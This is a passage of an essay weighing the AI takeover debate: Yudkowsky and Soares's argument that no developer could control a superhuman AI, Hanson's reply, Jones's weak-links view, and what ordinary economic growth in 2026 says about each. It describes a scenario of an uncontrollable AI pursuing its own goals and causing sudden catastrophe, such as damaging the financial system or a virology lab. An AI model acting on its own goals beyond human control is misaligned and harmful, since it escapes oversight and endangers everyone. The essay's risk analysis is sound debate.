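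In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that companies grow AIs through training without being able to choose what the AIs will want. They concluded that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international halt. This argument depends much less on a local takeover than Yudkowsky's 2008 case did. If no developer can control such a machine, a close race between four companies offers no protection and may make each of them less careful. Hanson's evidence that capability spreads is a good reply to the fear that one project will outgrow the world, but it doesn't address the argument that no developer could control a superhuman AI.

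Yudkowsky also explained in 2021 why he did not expect to see a warning in growth figures. He thought regulation and slow-moving industries could keep AI from having much effect on total output until an AI was powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. The economy could therefore grow at its usual rate until a sudden catastrophe.

Jones's economic work on weak links gives this view some support. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because every important task has to improve before the whole economy does. They may also bring the dangers forward, since breaking a single link can do great damage. Jones gives the example of a person using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI acting on its own goals also would not need to automate the economy before it could do this kind of damage.

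Ordinary growth in 2026 does little to count against Yudkowsky. Suppose such growth had a 95% chance under his view, and an 80% chance under the view that output would speed up visibly before any catastrophe. Seeing ordinary growth would then shift the odds between the two views by a factor of less than 1.2, in his favour. It also barely counts against Hanson, whose preferred dates for the transition were decades away. Even a long period of ordinary growth can't confirm Yudkowsky's view much, since nearly everyone else also expected growth to be ordinary for now.

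Christiano had made a more precise prediction, that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027, assuming that the boom in AI demand moderates. If superhuman AI arrives before 2028 and growth matches the IMF's forecast, the AI will have come well before any unusual growth, which is the order Yudkowsky expected.
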